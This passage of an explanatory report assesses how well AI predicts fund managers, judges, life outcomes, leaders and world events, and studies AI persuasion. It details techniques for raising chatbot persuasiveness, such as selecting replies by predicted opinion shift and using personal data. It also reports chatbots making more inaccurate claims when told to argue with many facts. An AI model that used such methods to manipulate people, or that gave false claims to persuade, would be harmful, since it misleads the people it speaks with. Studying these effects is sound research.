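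They do report another possible way to profit. Each quarter, they sorted stocks by how well the network had predicted the funds that held them. In the following quarter, the least predictable fifth outperformed the most predictable fifth by an annualised 4.24 percentage points. This gap is much larger than the one between funds, but the calculation leaves out trading costs and the delay before the holdings become public.

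### How a published prediction can undo itself

The profit shrank because other traders changed their behaviour, which the index funds couldn't easily do. Active managers can also adapt, and *Mimicking Finance* includes a mathematical model of how they might.

In the model, managers do two kinds of work. Routine work, *R*, is whatever an AI system can predict from past data, and original work, *N*, is the rest. The manager's performance is

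*A* × [*aR*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*N*^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where *A* is overall productivity, *a* is the importance of routine work, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Original work costs skilled managers less effort.

At first, investors see only the total amount of activity, *R* + *N*. Routine work takes fewer resources, so weaker managers can look as busy as skilled ones by doing more of it. Skilled managers then have little reason to put more resources into original work that nobody can recognise. Both kinds of manager end up doing mostly routine work for the same pay, which economists call a pooling equilibrium.

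Once investors have an AI system that predicts *R*, they can subtract it and pay only for what is left. Suppose *A* and *R* are both 1, while *a* and ρ are both one-half. If each unit of original work costs *c*, the manager chooses *N* to maximise

¼(1 + √*N*)² − *cN*,

and the best choice is *N* = 1/(4*c* − 1)². A skilled manager with a cost of 0.50 does 1 unit of original work. A weaker manager with a cost of 0.75 does only 0.25 units. Routine work then makes up 50% of the skilled manager's activity and 80% of the weaker manager's, so investors can tell them apart.

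The network's forecasts have become less accurate because people use them. The network learned from managers who gained little by being original, but the forecasts now give managers a reason to be. Accuracy falls most for the skilled managers, who change their behaviour most.

This good outcome for savers depends on managers being unable to fake original work. Subtracting the predicted trades leaves every trade the network failed to predict, including pointless ones, so a weak manager could look more original by buying and selling a few shares at random. Unlike random choices in matching pennies, these trades would cost money, and the fund's savers would pay for them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that managers might disguise what they do to defeat such tools.

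There is little evidence yet on which response is more common. If the AI era began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the data cover only 14 months of it, by Reuter's count. Prediction accuracy was rising slightly by then, so managers don't seem to have been trying to make themselves harder to predict.

### Forecasting the Supreme Court

The nine justices of the US Supreme Court don't compete for customers, and they explain their decisions in writing. They vote to affirm or reverse the decision of a lower court. They choose most of their own cases and tend to pick ones they suspect the lower court got wrong, so a forecaster who always predicts a reversal does quite well.

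*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes a contest between a simple algorithm and legal experts to predict US Supreme Court decisions in the term that began in 2002. The algorithm used six facts about each case, such as the type of party bringing it and whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative. It predicted 75% of outcomes correctly, while the experts averaged 59%. Taking the majority view of the experts on each case raised their score to 66%. In 2017, another team reported that a statistical model correctly predicted 70% of case outcomes and 72% of justices' votes when tested on nearly two centuries of decisions.

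Stiglitz's own system, the Experience Model, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, the language model that Centaur is also built on. He trained it on about 14 years of cases, using the lower court's decision, the parties' written arguments and the justices' questions at the hearing. He tested it on the term that began in October 2024 and retrained the two older models for comparison.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes | Cases |
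|---|---|---|
| Always predict a reversal | 65% | 73% |
| Six-fact algorithm, retrained | 68% | 72% |
| 2017 model, retrained on facts known at the hearing | 68% | 73% |
| Experience Model | 74% | 82% |
| People in an online prediction league | 81% | 76% |

The older models did no better at picking winners than always predicting a reversal. The Experience Model did better, but the Court decided fewer than sixty cases that term, so the model got only about five more right than that baseline and three or four more than people did. Both differences could easily be luck. People were much better at predicting individual votes, although they had the advantage of being able to follow the news and wait until just before the ruling.

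One forecaster can predict votes better than another but winners worse, because one or two votes decide close cases. If the Court splits 5–4 and a forecaster is wrong about only one justice in the majority, the forecaster gets eight of the nine votes right (89%) but predicts the wrong winner.

The Experience Model also gives probabilities, which a litigant deciding whether to settle would find more useful than a yes or no. Stiglitz measures them with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability of a reversal vote and *y* is 1 for a vote to reverse and 0 for a vote to affirm. Lower is better. The model scored 0.17, against 0.35 for a rule that is always certain of a reversal. But that is an easy rule to beat. Giving every vote a 65% chance of being a reversal would score

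0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² ≈ 0.23,

so the model's real improvement is about a quarter, not a half.

Llama 3.1 came out before the 2024 term began, so it can't have memorised the results. However, Stiglitz used other language models to extract information from the documents. If any of them had been trained on news of the rulings, the extracted information could contain hints about the results.

The model correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June. The Court usually leaves its most controversial cases until then, and these can be easy to predict because they tend to divide the justices along familiar political lines.

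### Chatbots as court-watchers

General language models have improved at this task, but their scores also need to be compared with a baseline. In early 2025, *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* reported that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 agreed with the courts 46% to 54% of the time in cases where the judges had disagreed with one another. Those models are now well out of date, and Stiglitz cites a 2026 study in which newer models, with suitable prompts, correctly predicted 76% to 82% of cases in the 2023 term, slightly fewer than the human crowd did.

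*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. They conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual votes came from sorting the justices into conservatives and liberals. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

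An earlier informal test found the same tendency. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes giving a popular AI model the written arguments from the 2024 term. The model predicted that the justices would be unanimous in 21% of cases, but they were unanimous in 42%. It may have learned to overestimate disagreement from news coverage, which concentrates on the cases that divide the Court.

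One impressive forecast is weak evidence that an AI system can predict judges' decisions. In *Chatrie v. United States*, a man challenged the police's use of his phone's location records. According to the National Law Review, three legal AI products all predicted after the hearing that the Supreme Court would reverse the decision against him. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, notes that press reports had suggested the opposite outcome, and that the Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search. The products picked the right side, though none predicted the 6–3 split, and anyone who always predicted a reversal would have picked the same side.

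### What the individual judge adds

*The Economist*'s SCOTUSbot uses a digital twin of each justice, built from their votes, speeches and writings, according to *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump*. A test of whether information about the individual helps has to separate it from information about the case.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test. Language models predicted how the justice who wrote each opinion answered the main legal question in 110 Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. The models received the facts and, instead of the justice's name, a profile of 14 numbers calculated beforehand from the justice's past opinions. One of the numbers places the justice between natural law, which ties law to morality, and legal positivism, which separates the two.

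The two authors in each case gave opposite answers. Without a profile, a model has the same information about both, so it gives the same answer twice and is right exactly half the time. With the profiles, ten models averaged 61.7% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%.

The profiles helped, but unevenly. Without them, the models sided with the majority 91% of the time. With them, the models were right about 83% of the justices who wrote for the majority but only 41% of the dissenters, so they still leaned heavily towards the winning side. The rulings were all public by mid-2025, so the models may have remembered many of the outcomes. They might also have recognised some justices from their unnamed profiles and remembered who had dissented. A fairer test would use cases the Court hadn't yet decided.

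### Lawyers and judges respond

A lawyer can use a forecast to decide which arguments to prepare. Neal Katyal, who argued against President Trump's tariffs at the Supreme Court, used an AI model trained on 25 years of the Court's papers. *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns* (Fischer, 2026) reports Katyal's claim that the model predicted the justices' questions "almost verbatim". This is one lawyer's account of one case, and an experienced colleague might have predicted many of the same questions.

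Justice Sonia Sotomayor responded to reports of accurate forecasts by saying that the justices were "way too predictable". In the fuller version of her remarks in the Washington Examiner's *Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*, she worried that they might not be opening their minds enough to new ideas. If judges acted on this concern, forecasts could become less accurate, as they do in the model of fund managers. But a judge who voted differently just to be less predictable would be unfair to the people in the case.

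Stiglitz thinks courts should control prediction through the information they release. An appeals court could wait longer before announcing which judges will hear a case. Courts could also publish unsigned opinions or stop publishing dissents, as the European Court of Justice does. He would keep some prediction, because people need to know roughly how a court will treat them in order to obey the law or settle a dispute. But if everyone with a weak case settled, courts would have fewer chances to reconsider old rules.

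Leaving an opinion unsigned gives a judge only limited protection from being identified. Texas Law's *AI Unmasks Unsigned Supreme Court Opinions* (2025) describes a language model that researchers trained on 4,069 opinions by 17 justices to identify who probably wrote unsigned ones. Stiglitz points out that this works only because the justices sign most of their opinions. Such a model could not be trained for a court that never signed its opinions.

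### Choosing a judge

Lawyers at the Supreme Court cannot choose among its nine justices, but litigants in lower courts can sometimes choose where to sue, a practice called forum-shopping. Suppose two courts could hear a claim worth €100,000, and one upholds 60% of such claims while the other upholds 40%. Choosing the first is worth €20,000 on average, if the difference comes from the judges and not from the cases they hear. The claimant can make this choice from the two averages, without predicting the particular ruling. Assigning cases to judges at random stops people from choosing between judges in the same court, but they can still choose between courts.

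Judges seem to differ enough that modelling them individually can improve predictions. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) analysed 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors for judges to consider but doesn't say how to weigh them. Zambrano trained some models on a single judge's rulings and a general model on rulings by many judges, with 20 to 100 times as much data. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.9%, compared with 82.6% for the general model. F1 combines the share of a model's predictions of an outcome that are correct with the share of actual cases of that outcome it finds.

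The comparison may somewhat overstate the importance of individual habits, because 92.9% is the best result among several judges. The most common outcome, living with the mother, accounted for 67% of all rulings, and a judge who chose it nearly every time would be very easy to predict. Zambrano also found that what a model had learned about one judge didn't carry over to others, which is better evidence that the judges differed. Some of that difference could still come from the families who live near each court.

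Rulings also differed widely between courts. Children divided their time between both parents in 20% of the rulings from Pau but only 5% of those from Montpellier, although each court supplied fewer than 200 rulings. Separated parents can't easily take advantage of this, because their court normally depends on where the family lives. Companies that operate in many places often have more choice of court.

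### France's ban on profiling judges

In March 2019, France made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use the identities of judges or court clerks for "evaluating, analyzing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices" (translation from the ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*). The same reform made court decisions available to everyone for free in electronic form, which would have made this kind of analysis much easier.

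One trigger for the French ban on naming judges was a machine-learning study that found large differences between judges in asylum cases, according to Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019). Legal Futures' *French law banning naming of judges “will not stop analytics”* reports that judges demanded the ban after seeing public information suggesting that some of them routinely rejected asylum applications.

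McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions* explains the law as a way to limit forum-shopping. Another argument for the law is that it protects judges, since a ranking can expose them to threats or to pressure to rule differently. A ranking can also be misleading. A judge who happens to hear more applications from people with weak claims will reject more applications and look harsh in a table of rejection rates, even if every decision is correct.

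Verfassungsblog argues that the law goes much too far, because it covers traditional legal scholarship on a named judge's reasoning as well as statistics. The ban also hides the problem that the asylum study uncovered. If an applicant's chances depend on which judge hears the case, the public has a strong reason to know. Random assignment would reduce forum-shopping without suppressing that information, though it wouldn't make the judges more consistent.

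A ban is unlikely to stop private forecasting either. Lawyers have always shared their impressions of particular judges, and those at a large firm can ask hundreds of colleagues. Published statistics would give some of that knowledge to people who can't afford such a firm. Zambrano complied with French privacy law by replacing the judges' names with pseudonyms. His readers can see that the judges differ, but a parent waiting for a hearing can't look up the judge who will decide the case.

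## Life outcomes, political leaders and world events: prediction in open-ended settings

A judge hearing an appeal has to affirm or reverse, and Cohen's network only had to predict whether a fund would buy, sell or hold. Outside courts and markets, forecasters often have no such list of options and may have to predict years ahead. The best-known test of such long-range prediction used data on the lives of several thousand American children.

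### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study follows children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers questioned their parents and teachers, visited their homes, tested their vocabulary and, when the children were nine, questioned them too. By then the study had collected 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on a 2017 contest to predict the results from age 15 before outside researchers could see them. Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton critic of social prediction, is a co-author.

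The contest had six outcomes: the child's school grades and persistence ("grit"), the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted, the main carer had lost a job, or the carer had taken part in job training. Teams received the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries, many using machine learning. The score was

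*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors if everyone gets the average).

A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than predicting the average for every family, and 1 means they were perfect. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports that the best entries scored 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Even a score of 0.19 reduces the typical error by only about 10%, because √(1 − 0.19) is 0.90. A score of 0.05 reduces it by 2.5%.

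The organisers also built a baseline from four facts: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome being predicted, or a close proxy, at age nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this baseline, which beat many of the 160 teams.

For eviction, job loss and job training, the models made their largest errors on the families who experienced the event. They gave nearly everyone a low probability, and the families who were later evicted mostly looked like the others. A dishonest lender looking for people about to lose their homes would have wanted to find those families.

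### Why the errors remained

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, then interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families about the child's life. They focused on grades and mostly chose children whose grades had been much higher or lower than the winning model predicted. The main interviewer did not know how each child's grades compared with the prediction.

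They divide the average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Some error is irreducible because children with identical survey answers can get different grades. Learning error is the additional error that arises when the model's estimate of the average grade for such children is wrong. Suppose half of the children who gave the same answers have a grade average of 2 and the other half have 4. The best possible prediction is 3, which has a squared error of 1 for every child. A model that predicts 2.5 has squared errors of 0.25 and 2.25, or 1.25 on average. The irreducible error is 1, and the learning error is the remaining 0.25.

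The interviews suggested several ways children who looked the same in the data could end up with different grades (on a scale from 1 to 4).

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the data missed | Could a better survey by age nine have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed | No, it happened later |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent one term of online school in the basement, often playing video games | No, it happened later |
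| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt gave the family a lot of help | Yes, by asking about them |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought, and her mother sometimes threw her out | Partly, with a more detailed question |

Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the worst answer available. Charles's grades recovered after his mother made him work upstairs again, so the same model's prediction might have been about right if the survey had taken place a term later.

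Data on more children would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. Asking more questions would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the model would have more to learn from the same number of children. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 facts to 1,000, a model that allowed for each fact's own effect and the combined effect of each pair would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from data on 2,121 children.

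These interviews can't show how much of the total error was irreducible. The researchers chose mostly children whose outcomes had been predicted badly, and a striking event in a child's life isn't necessarily the reason for the child's grades, since some children whose fathers die keep doing well at school. The contest's 160 entries were closer to each other than to the true outcomes, and every team missed the same few families badly, which suggests that the limit was in the data rather than in any team's method. But all the teams learned from the same small set of children, so they could also have shared the same learning error.

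*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024), a reply to Lundberg and his co-authors, objects to the word "irreducible". It argues that an outcome is only ever unpredictable from a particular set of information, and that nobody can say what better measurements would achieve. Lundberg's team largely agrees, since under their definition the irreducible error changes when the information does. The disagreement matters more for someone like Lola than for Bella. A company with the phone records of Lola's family might have noticed the neighbour and the aunt, but in Bella's case it would have had to foresee an unexpected death.

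Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions to be more accurate when they cover a very short time, such as a day, or when a person's past result is a good guide to the next one. They consider these cases exceptions among the predictions that matter to policymakers, but such cases may be normal for an exploiter, because a seller usually wants to know what a customer will do this week. The chess models in this report predict a choice a few seconds ahead from positions that contain nearly everything relevant, whereas the Fragile Families teams had to predict six years ahead.

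### Records of a whole country

Government registers can supply far more cases than any survey. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) trained a network called life2vec on Danish records of jobs, income, addresses and hospital visits. They turned each event into a short "sentence" of codes. A month's pay, for example, might become codes for the job, the town and the income level. They represented each person's life from 2008 to 2015 as a dated sequence of these sentences.

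The researchers first trained the network to fill in codes they had hidden, much as language models learn from text with missing words. They then trained it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years from January 2016. They concluded that accurate individual predictions are possible with detailed enough data, and contrasted this with the Fragile Families result.

Life2vec scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely yes-or-no predictions match the outcomes. Random guessing scores 0, and so does always predicting survival, even though that would be right about nearly everyone in this age group. Life2vec's score was 11% better than the baselines, which ranged from a formula using only age and sex to a recurrent network that read the same life sequences (Savcisens et al., 2023, preprint). If 11% is the relative improvement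 on the strongest baseline, that baseline scored about 0.37. An older type of network could therefore achieve much of the predictive power with the same data.

A model that scores 0.41 on a sample where half the people died can be wrong about nearly everyone it predicts will die when deaths are rare. A model would get that score if it was right about 70.5% of those who died and 70.5% of those who survived. If an insurer used that model on 10,000 customers, of whom 100 will die, it would flag about 70 of those 100, along with about 2,920 people who will live. Only 2.4% of the flagged customers would die, compared with 0.4% of the rest. An insurer could make money from that difference, although it could already predict some of it from customers' age and sex.

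The model's failures resemble Bella's case. The researchers examined five deaths in or near the region of lowest predicted risk. Two were accidents, two were cancers and one was a heart attack, and the researchers would expect all five to be hard to predict from a record of past events.

Death also isn't a decision, and hospital records give direct warning of many deaths. Life2vec's second test was closer to this report's subject. Using survey data from 9,794 people, it predicted how strongly they agreed with four statements related to extraversion, such as whether they often speak on behalf of a group. It did better than a recurrent network on all four, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. The researchers say nobody should use life2vec to make judgements about specific individuals.

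Having a child is more often a choice, and *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026) found that it is hard to predict. One of the models it tested, which worked much like life2vec, was trained on about 19 million life sequences and then fine-tuned to estimate each person's chance of having a child. That is thousands of times more sequences than the Fragile Families contest had families, so a shortage of cases can't fully explain why births are hard to predict. Registers record pay and addresses, but not whether a couple has been talking about having a baby.

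*Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) converted Swedish register data into ordinary text so that existing language models could use it to predict house moves. It concludes that this works well and avoids the problems caused by changes in the registers' codes. Such predictions are now easier to attempt because researchers don't have to train a model from scratch, but this doesn't show that house moves are highly predictable.

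### Simulated presidents

Intelligence agencies want to predict what particular people will do, and those people have good reasons to hide their plans. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report, describes a tool that the CIA had developed over the previous two years. Analysts can question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, which answer in character. Analysts have long used secret and public information to write profiles that help predict leaders' behaviour, and the chatbot now helps with that work.

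There are no public figures for how accurate the CIA's AI chatbot is. GZERO Media's *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* quotes Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, who praised the tool as an example of building an app faster and more cheaply. Neither low cost nor popularity with analysts would show that the tool is right about foreign presidents.

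Even the agency might find its accuracy hard to measure. Suppose that a leader leaves things as they are 70% of the time, so that a rule of "no change" is right 70% of the time, and that the simulated leader is right 80% of the time. To separate the two by two standard errors, the agency would need about

(2/0.10)² × 0.7 × 0.3 = 84

independent decisions by that leader, each with a forecast written down beforehand. Few leaders make that many comparable decisions about war, sanctions or treaties. The agency could combine the results for dozens of leaders, which would show whether the method works on average but not whether to trust the simulation of any one of them.

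The source material is also a problem. Much of what a president says in public is written by speechwriters and meant to influence foreign governments, including their intelligence agencies. A chatbot trained on speeches could predict the next speech very well and still fail to predict an invasion. Secret intelligence may help, but there would be less of it. The survey twins had an easier task, because the people they imitated were answering anonymously and had no reason to bluff, but the twins still did poorly on new kinds of question.

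A simulated leader may still be useful even if it is inaccurate, for example if its answers include an objection that an analyst hadn't considered. The risk is that a fluent answer in the leader's voice feels more like evidence than a written profile does, even if both come from the same information.

### Language models in wargames

Wargames allow a more open-ended test, because researchers can put people and language models in the same invented crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared national security experts with language models that simulated teams of players, using a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions.

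The simulated and human players agreed on about half of the 21 actions and differed systematically on the rest. This compares how the two groups behaved overall, so it doesn't show that the models predicted half of the experts' decisions. Some agreement is also easy to achieve, since a model could match people on an extreme action just by almost never choosing it. A useful baseline would be how well one group of experts predicts another, or how well one could predict the experts by picking the most popular actions.

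The results also depended on the model and how the researchers used it. Having a model write out a discussion between the players, instead of only stating a team's actions, changed how many actions it chose and how aggressive they were, even though the simulated players had little real interaction. An analyst trying to predict how hawkish a foreign government would be could therefore get different answers by changing the prompt.

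The most important failure for predicting individuals was that the simulations could not account for the players' backgrounds and personal preferences. The models could partly predict what a typical expert would do, but describing a particular expert did not improve their predictions of that person's behaviour. The paper advises against using language models for such purposes in the real world.

Those models are now more than two years old, and newer ones may do much better. Even a better score wouldn't show that they can predict real leaders, because an expert pretending to be a president risks nothing by ordering an attack. Cicero's success doesn't show this either, because Diplomacy is also a bounded game.

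### AI catches up with the best forecasters

AI has made much clearer progress in forecasting events such as elections, court rulings and price changes. In forecasting tournaments, people and programs give a probability for each possible answer, and the organisers score these forecasts once the result is known.

AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won it, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). A bot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro had come only 37th in the summer 2025 cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He had changed his mind by August 2026 (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville 2026), though by then he was working with a company that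 makes AI forecasters.

Metaculus, the company that runs the cup, also compares a team of its best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bots' score for each season, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals were ahead.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
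| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could really be about 6 points better. Even that would be a big change from the 20-point gap of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

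In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion about a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The comparison is less direct than Metaculus's because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done since.

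Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the finding in *Not So Fast*. It says language models haven't matched its superforecasters in its own work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It also says Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten the bots "by a large margin" in every season. That was true for much of 2024 and 2025, but the margins in 2026 are tiny.

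Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, and argue that skilled people are already close to the limit of accuracy. These results are consistent with the prediction so far, since AI has matched a professional team but not clearly beaten it. If skilled people are close to the limit, the bots' scores should now level off near zero. A large lead for the bots over the next few seasons would show that people were not close to the limit.

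Accurate forecasts can make money on prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, repeats a founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on one such market, Kalshi. If the story is true, luck is an unlikely explanation, because in a fair game no betting system gives someone with $35 more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of reaching $2 million. But this is one founder's account of his own product, and people whose bots lost money don't usually publicise it. The profit could also have come partly from reacting to news faster than other traders. Either way, the AI would have profited from people who had misjudged an event, without needing any information about them.

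### Why an event is easier to forecast than a person

Many events depend on a large number of people, whose unpredictable choices tend to cancel out. Suppose each of 100 members of a parliament has a 60% chance of supporting a bill, independently of the others. A forecaster who predicts that a particular member will support it is right only 60% of the time, but the bill gets at least 51 votes about 97% of the time. If the decision belongs to one president who has the same 60% chance of supporting the bill, its chance of passing is only 60%.

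A forecaster can also score well on rare events without knowing who will cause them. If war breaks out at 2% of tense borders each year, someone who gives every border a 2% chance will have a Brier score of about 0.02, where 0 is perfect. That forecast is useful to an insurer with ships near all of them, but it doesn't help a general who needs to know whether one particular neighbour is about to attack.

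Tournament questions also remove much of what makes open-ended settings difficult. A question such as "Will the president dismiss the defence minister by 1 March?" specifies the action, the deadline and the two possible answers. Whoever wrote it has already done some of the hardest work by thinking of the dismissal. An adviser trying to anticipate the president's next move has to come up with the possibilities first, and may miss the one the president chooses.

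Unlike earthquakes, leaders can also react to forecasts. A government planning a surprise attack benefits if others think an attack is unlikely, so it may act to keep the forecast probability low. Shannon's ideal opponent beat the penny-matching machine in the same way.

The headline results from Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute are averages over many kinds of question, with no separate score for questions that depend on a single leader's decision, so AI's success in these tournaments doesn't show that it can predict leaders. Good Judgment gives one example close to this, about the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, where a small committee sets interest rates. When some prominent news came out, the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, because the Fed itself had given no new signal, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI that follows market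 prices would have moved with the market. This is a single case chosen by a company with an interest in the answer, but the weakness it describes would matter for predicting leaders, because an AI that mainly repeats the market's forecast makes no independent prediction of what a leader will do.

Organisers could fill this gap quite easily by labelling the questions that depend on one person, such as vetoes, resignations and dismissals, and comparing the bots' scores on them with those of a rule that always predicts no change. Metaculus had 297 scored questions in spring 2026, so a few seasons might supply enough questions of this kind.

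Someone who wants to influence a leader needs to forecast how the leader would respond to different actions. A government considering sanctions, for example, wants to know what the other side would do with them and without them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the challenges that remain now that AI matches the best people on ordinary questions. They are difficult to score because if the government imposes sanctions, nobody finds out whether the forecast for the other case was right. The adversary in the two-button experiment could practise on simulated players, but a government can't repeat a real crisis with the same president to test a different action.

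## Conversation and advice: does knowing the person help to sway them?

A chatbot can have the same argument with thousands of people and record how each one responds. Researchers have used such conversations to study whether AI can change people's minds and whether personalisation helps, two questions that are easy to confuse. Personalisation means adapting a message, offer or price to data about the person who receives it.

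### GPT-4 as a debating opponent

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans hold ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either GPT-4 or another participant, and argued for a side the researchers picked at random. Some opponents received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

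The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

An 81% increase turns even odds into odds of 1.81 to 1. So when GPT-4 with personal data and the human weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time (1.81/2.81).

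That result mixes the two questions, because it compares a machine that had the data with a person who didn't. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of personalisation. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The original article called this difference statistically significant (p = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error and gives the correct value as 0.07. It now concludes that this comparison can't establish that personalisation helps.

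GPT-4's writing style was almost the same with and without the data. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data changed which issues it raised.

### A much larger experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers varied the models' size, training, instructions and access to personal data, and measured how much each change added to the average shift in opinion.

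| Change to the chatbot | Added shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a model of persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.50 |

The study tested three kinds of personalisation. The simplest gave the chatbot the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it. The other two also used nine demographic and political facts about the person, either to train the chatbot or to help it choose between possible replies. None increased the shift in people's ratings by more than 1 point. The average shift across everything tested was 9.4 points, and personal data accounted for about a twentieth of it.

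The fourth row of the table is the closest to this report's subject because its system, like the trained adversary in the two-button task, steers people by using a model of how they respond. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a small open model that could run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. But it added only about 0.6 points to the leading commercial models, which were already good at persuasion.

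Most of the persuasive effect seems to have come from the amount of information. Each extra factual claim went with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between the versions tested. But claims were less reliable when the chatbot made more of them. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, against 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't appear to have helped, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive.

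### Why the two experiments disagree about personal data

The two studies may not disagree. Salvi's team had only 150 people debating each version of GPT-4, so their confidence interval is very wide, from −2.9% to +127.6%. If answers in the larger experiment had a standard deviation of around 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points would be roughly a 3% increase in the odds, which is inside that interval.

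If the difference is real, one likely reason is message length. Salvi's team told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had room for few arguments, and knowing the other person's politics could help it choose them. A chatbot that can make 20 claims has less need for that knowledge, because some of the claims will probably appeal to almost anyone.

A chatbot without a profile also gets information about the person during the conversation, because people explain their objections as they argue. What they write is often more relevant to the issue than their age or job. Both experiments therefore measured the effect of adding profile data to a system that could already respond to the individual.

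Earlier tests used single messages, which can't adapt in this way, and their results were also mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the recipient's psychological profile. But *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage from targeting GPT-4's political messages, even when it used more facts about each person. That study suggests that the same argument for a policy may work best for nearly everyone, or that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe.

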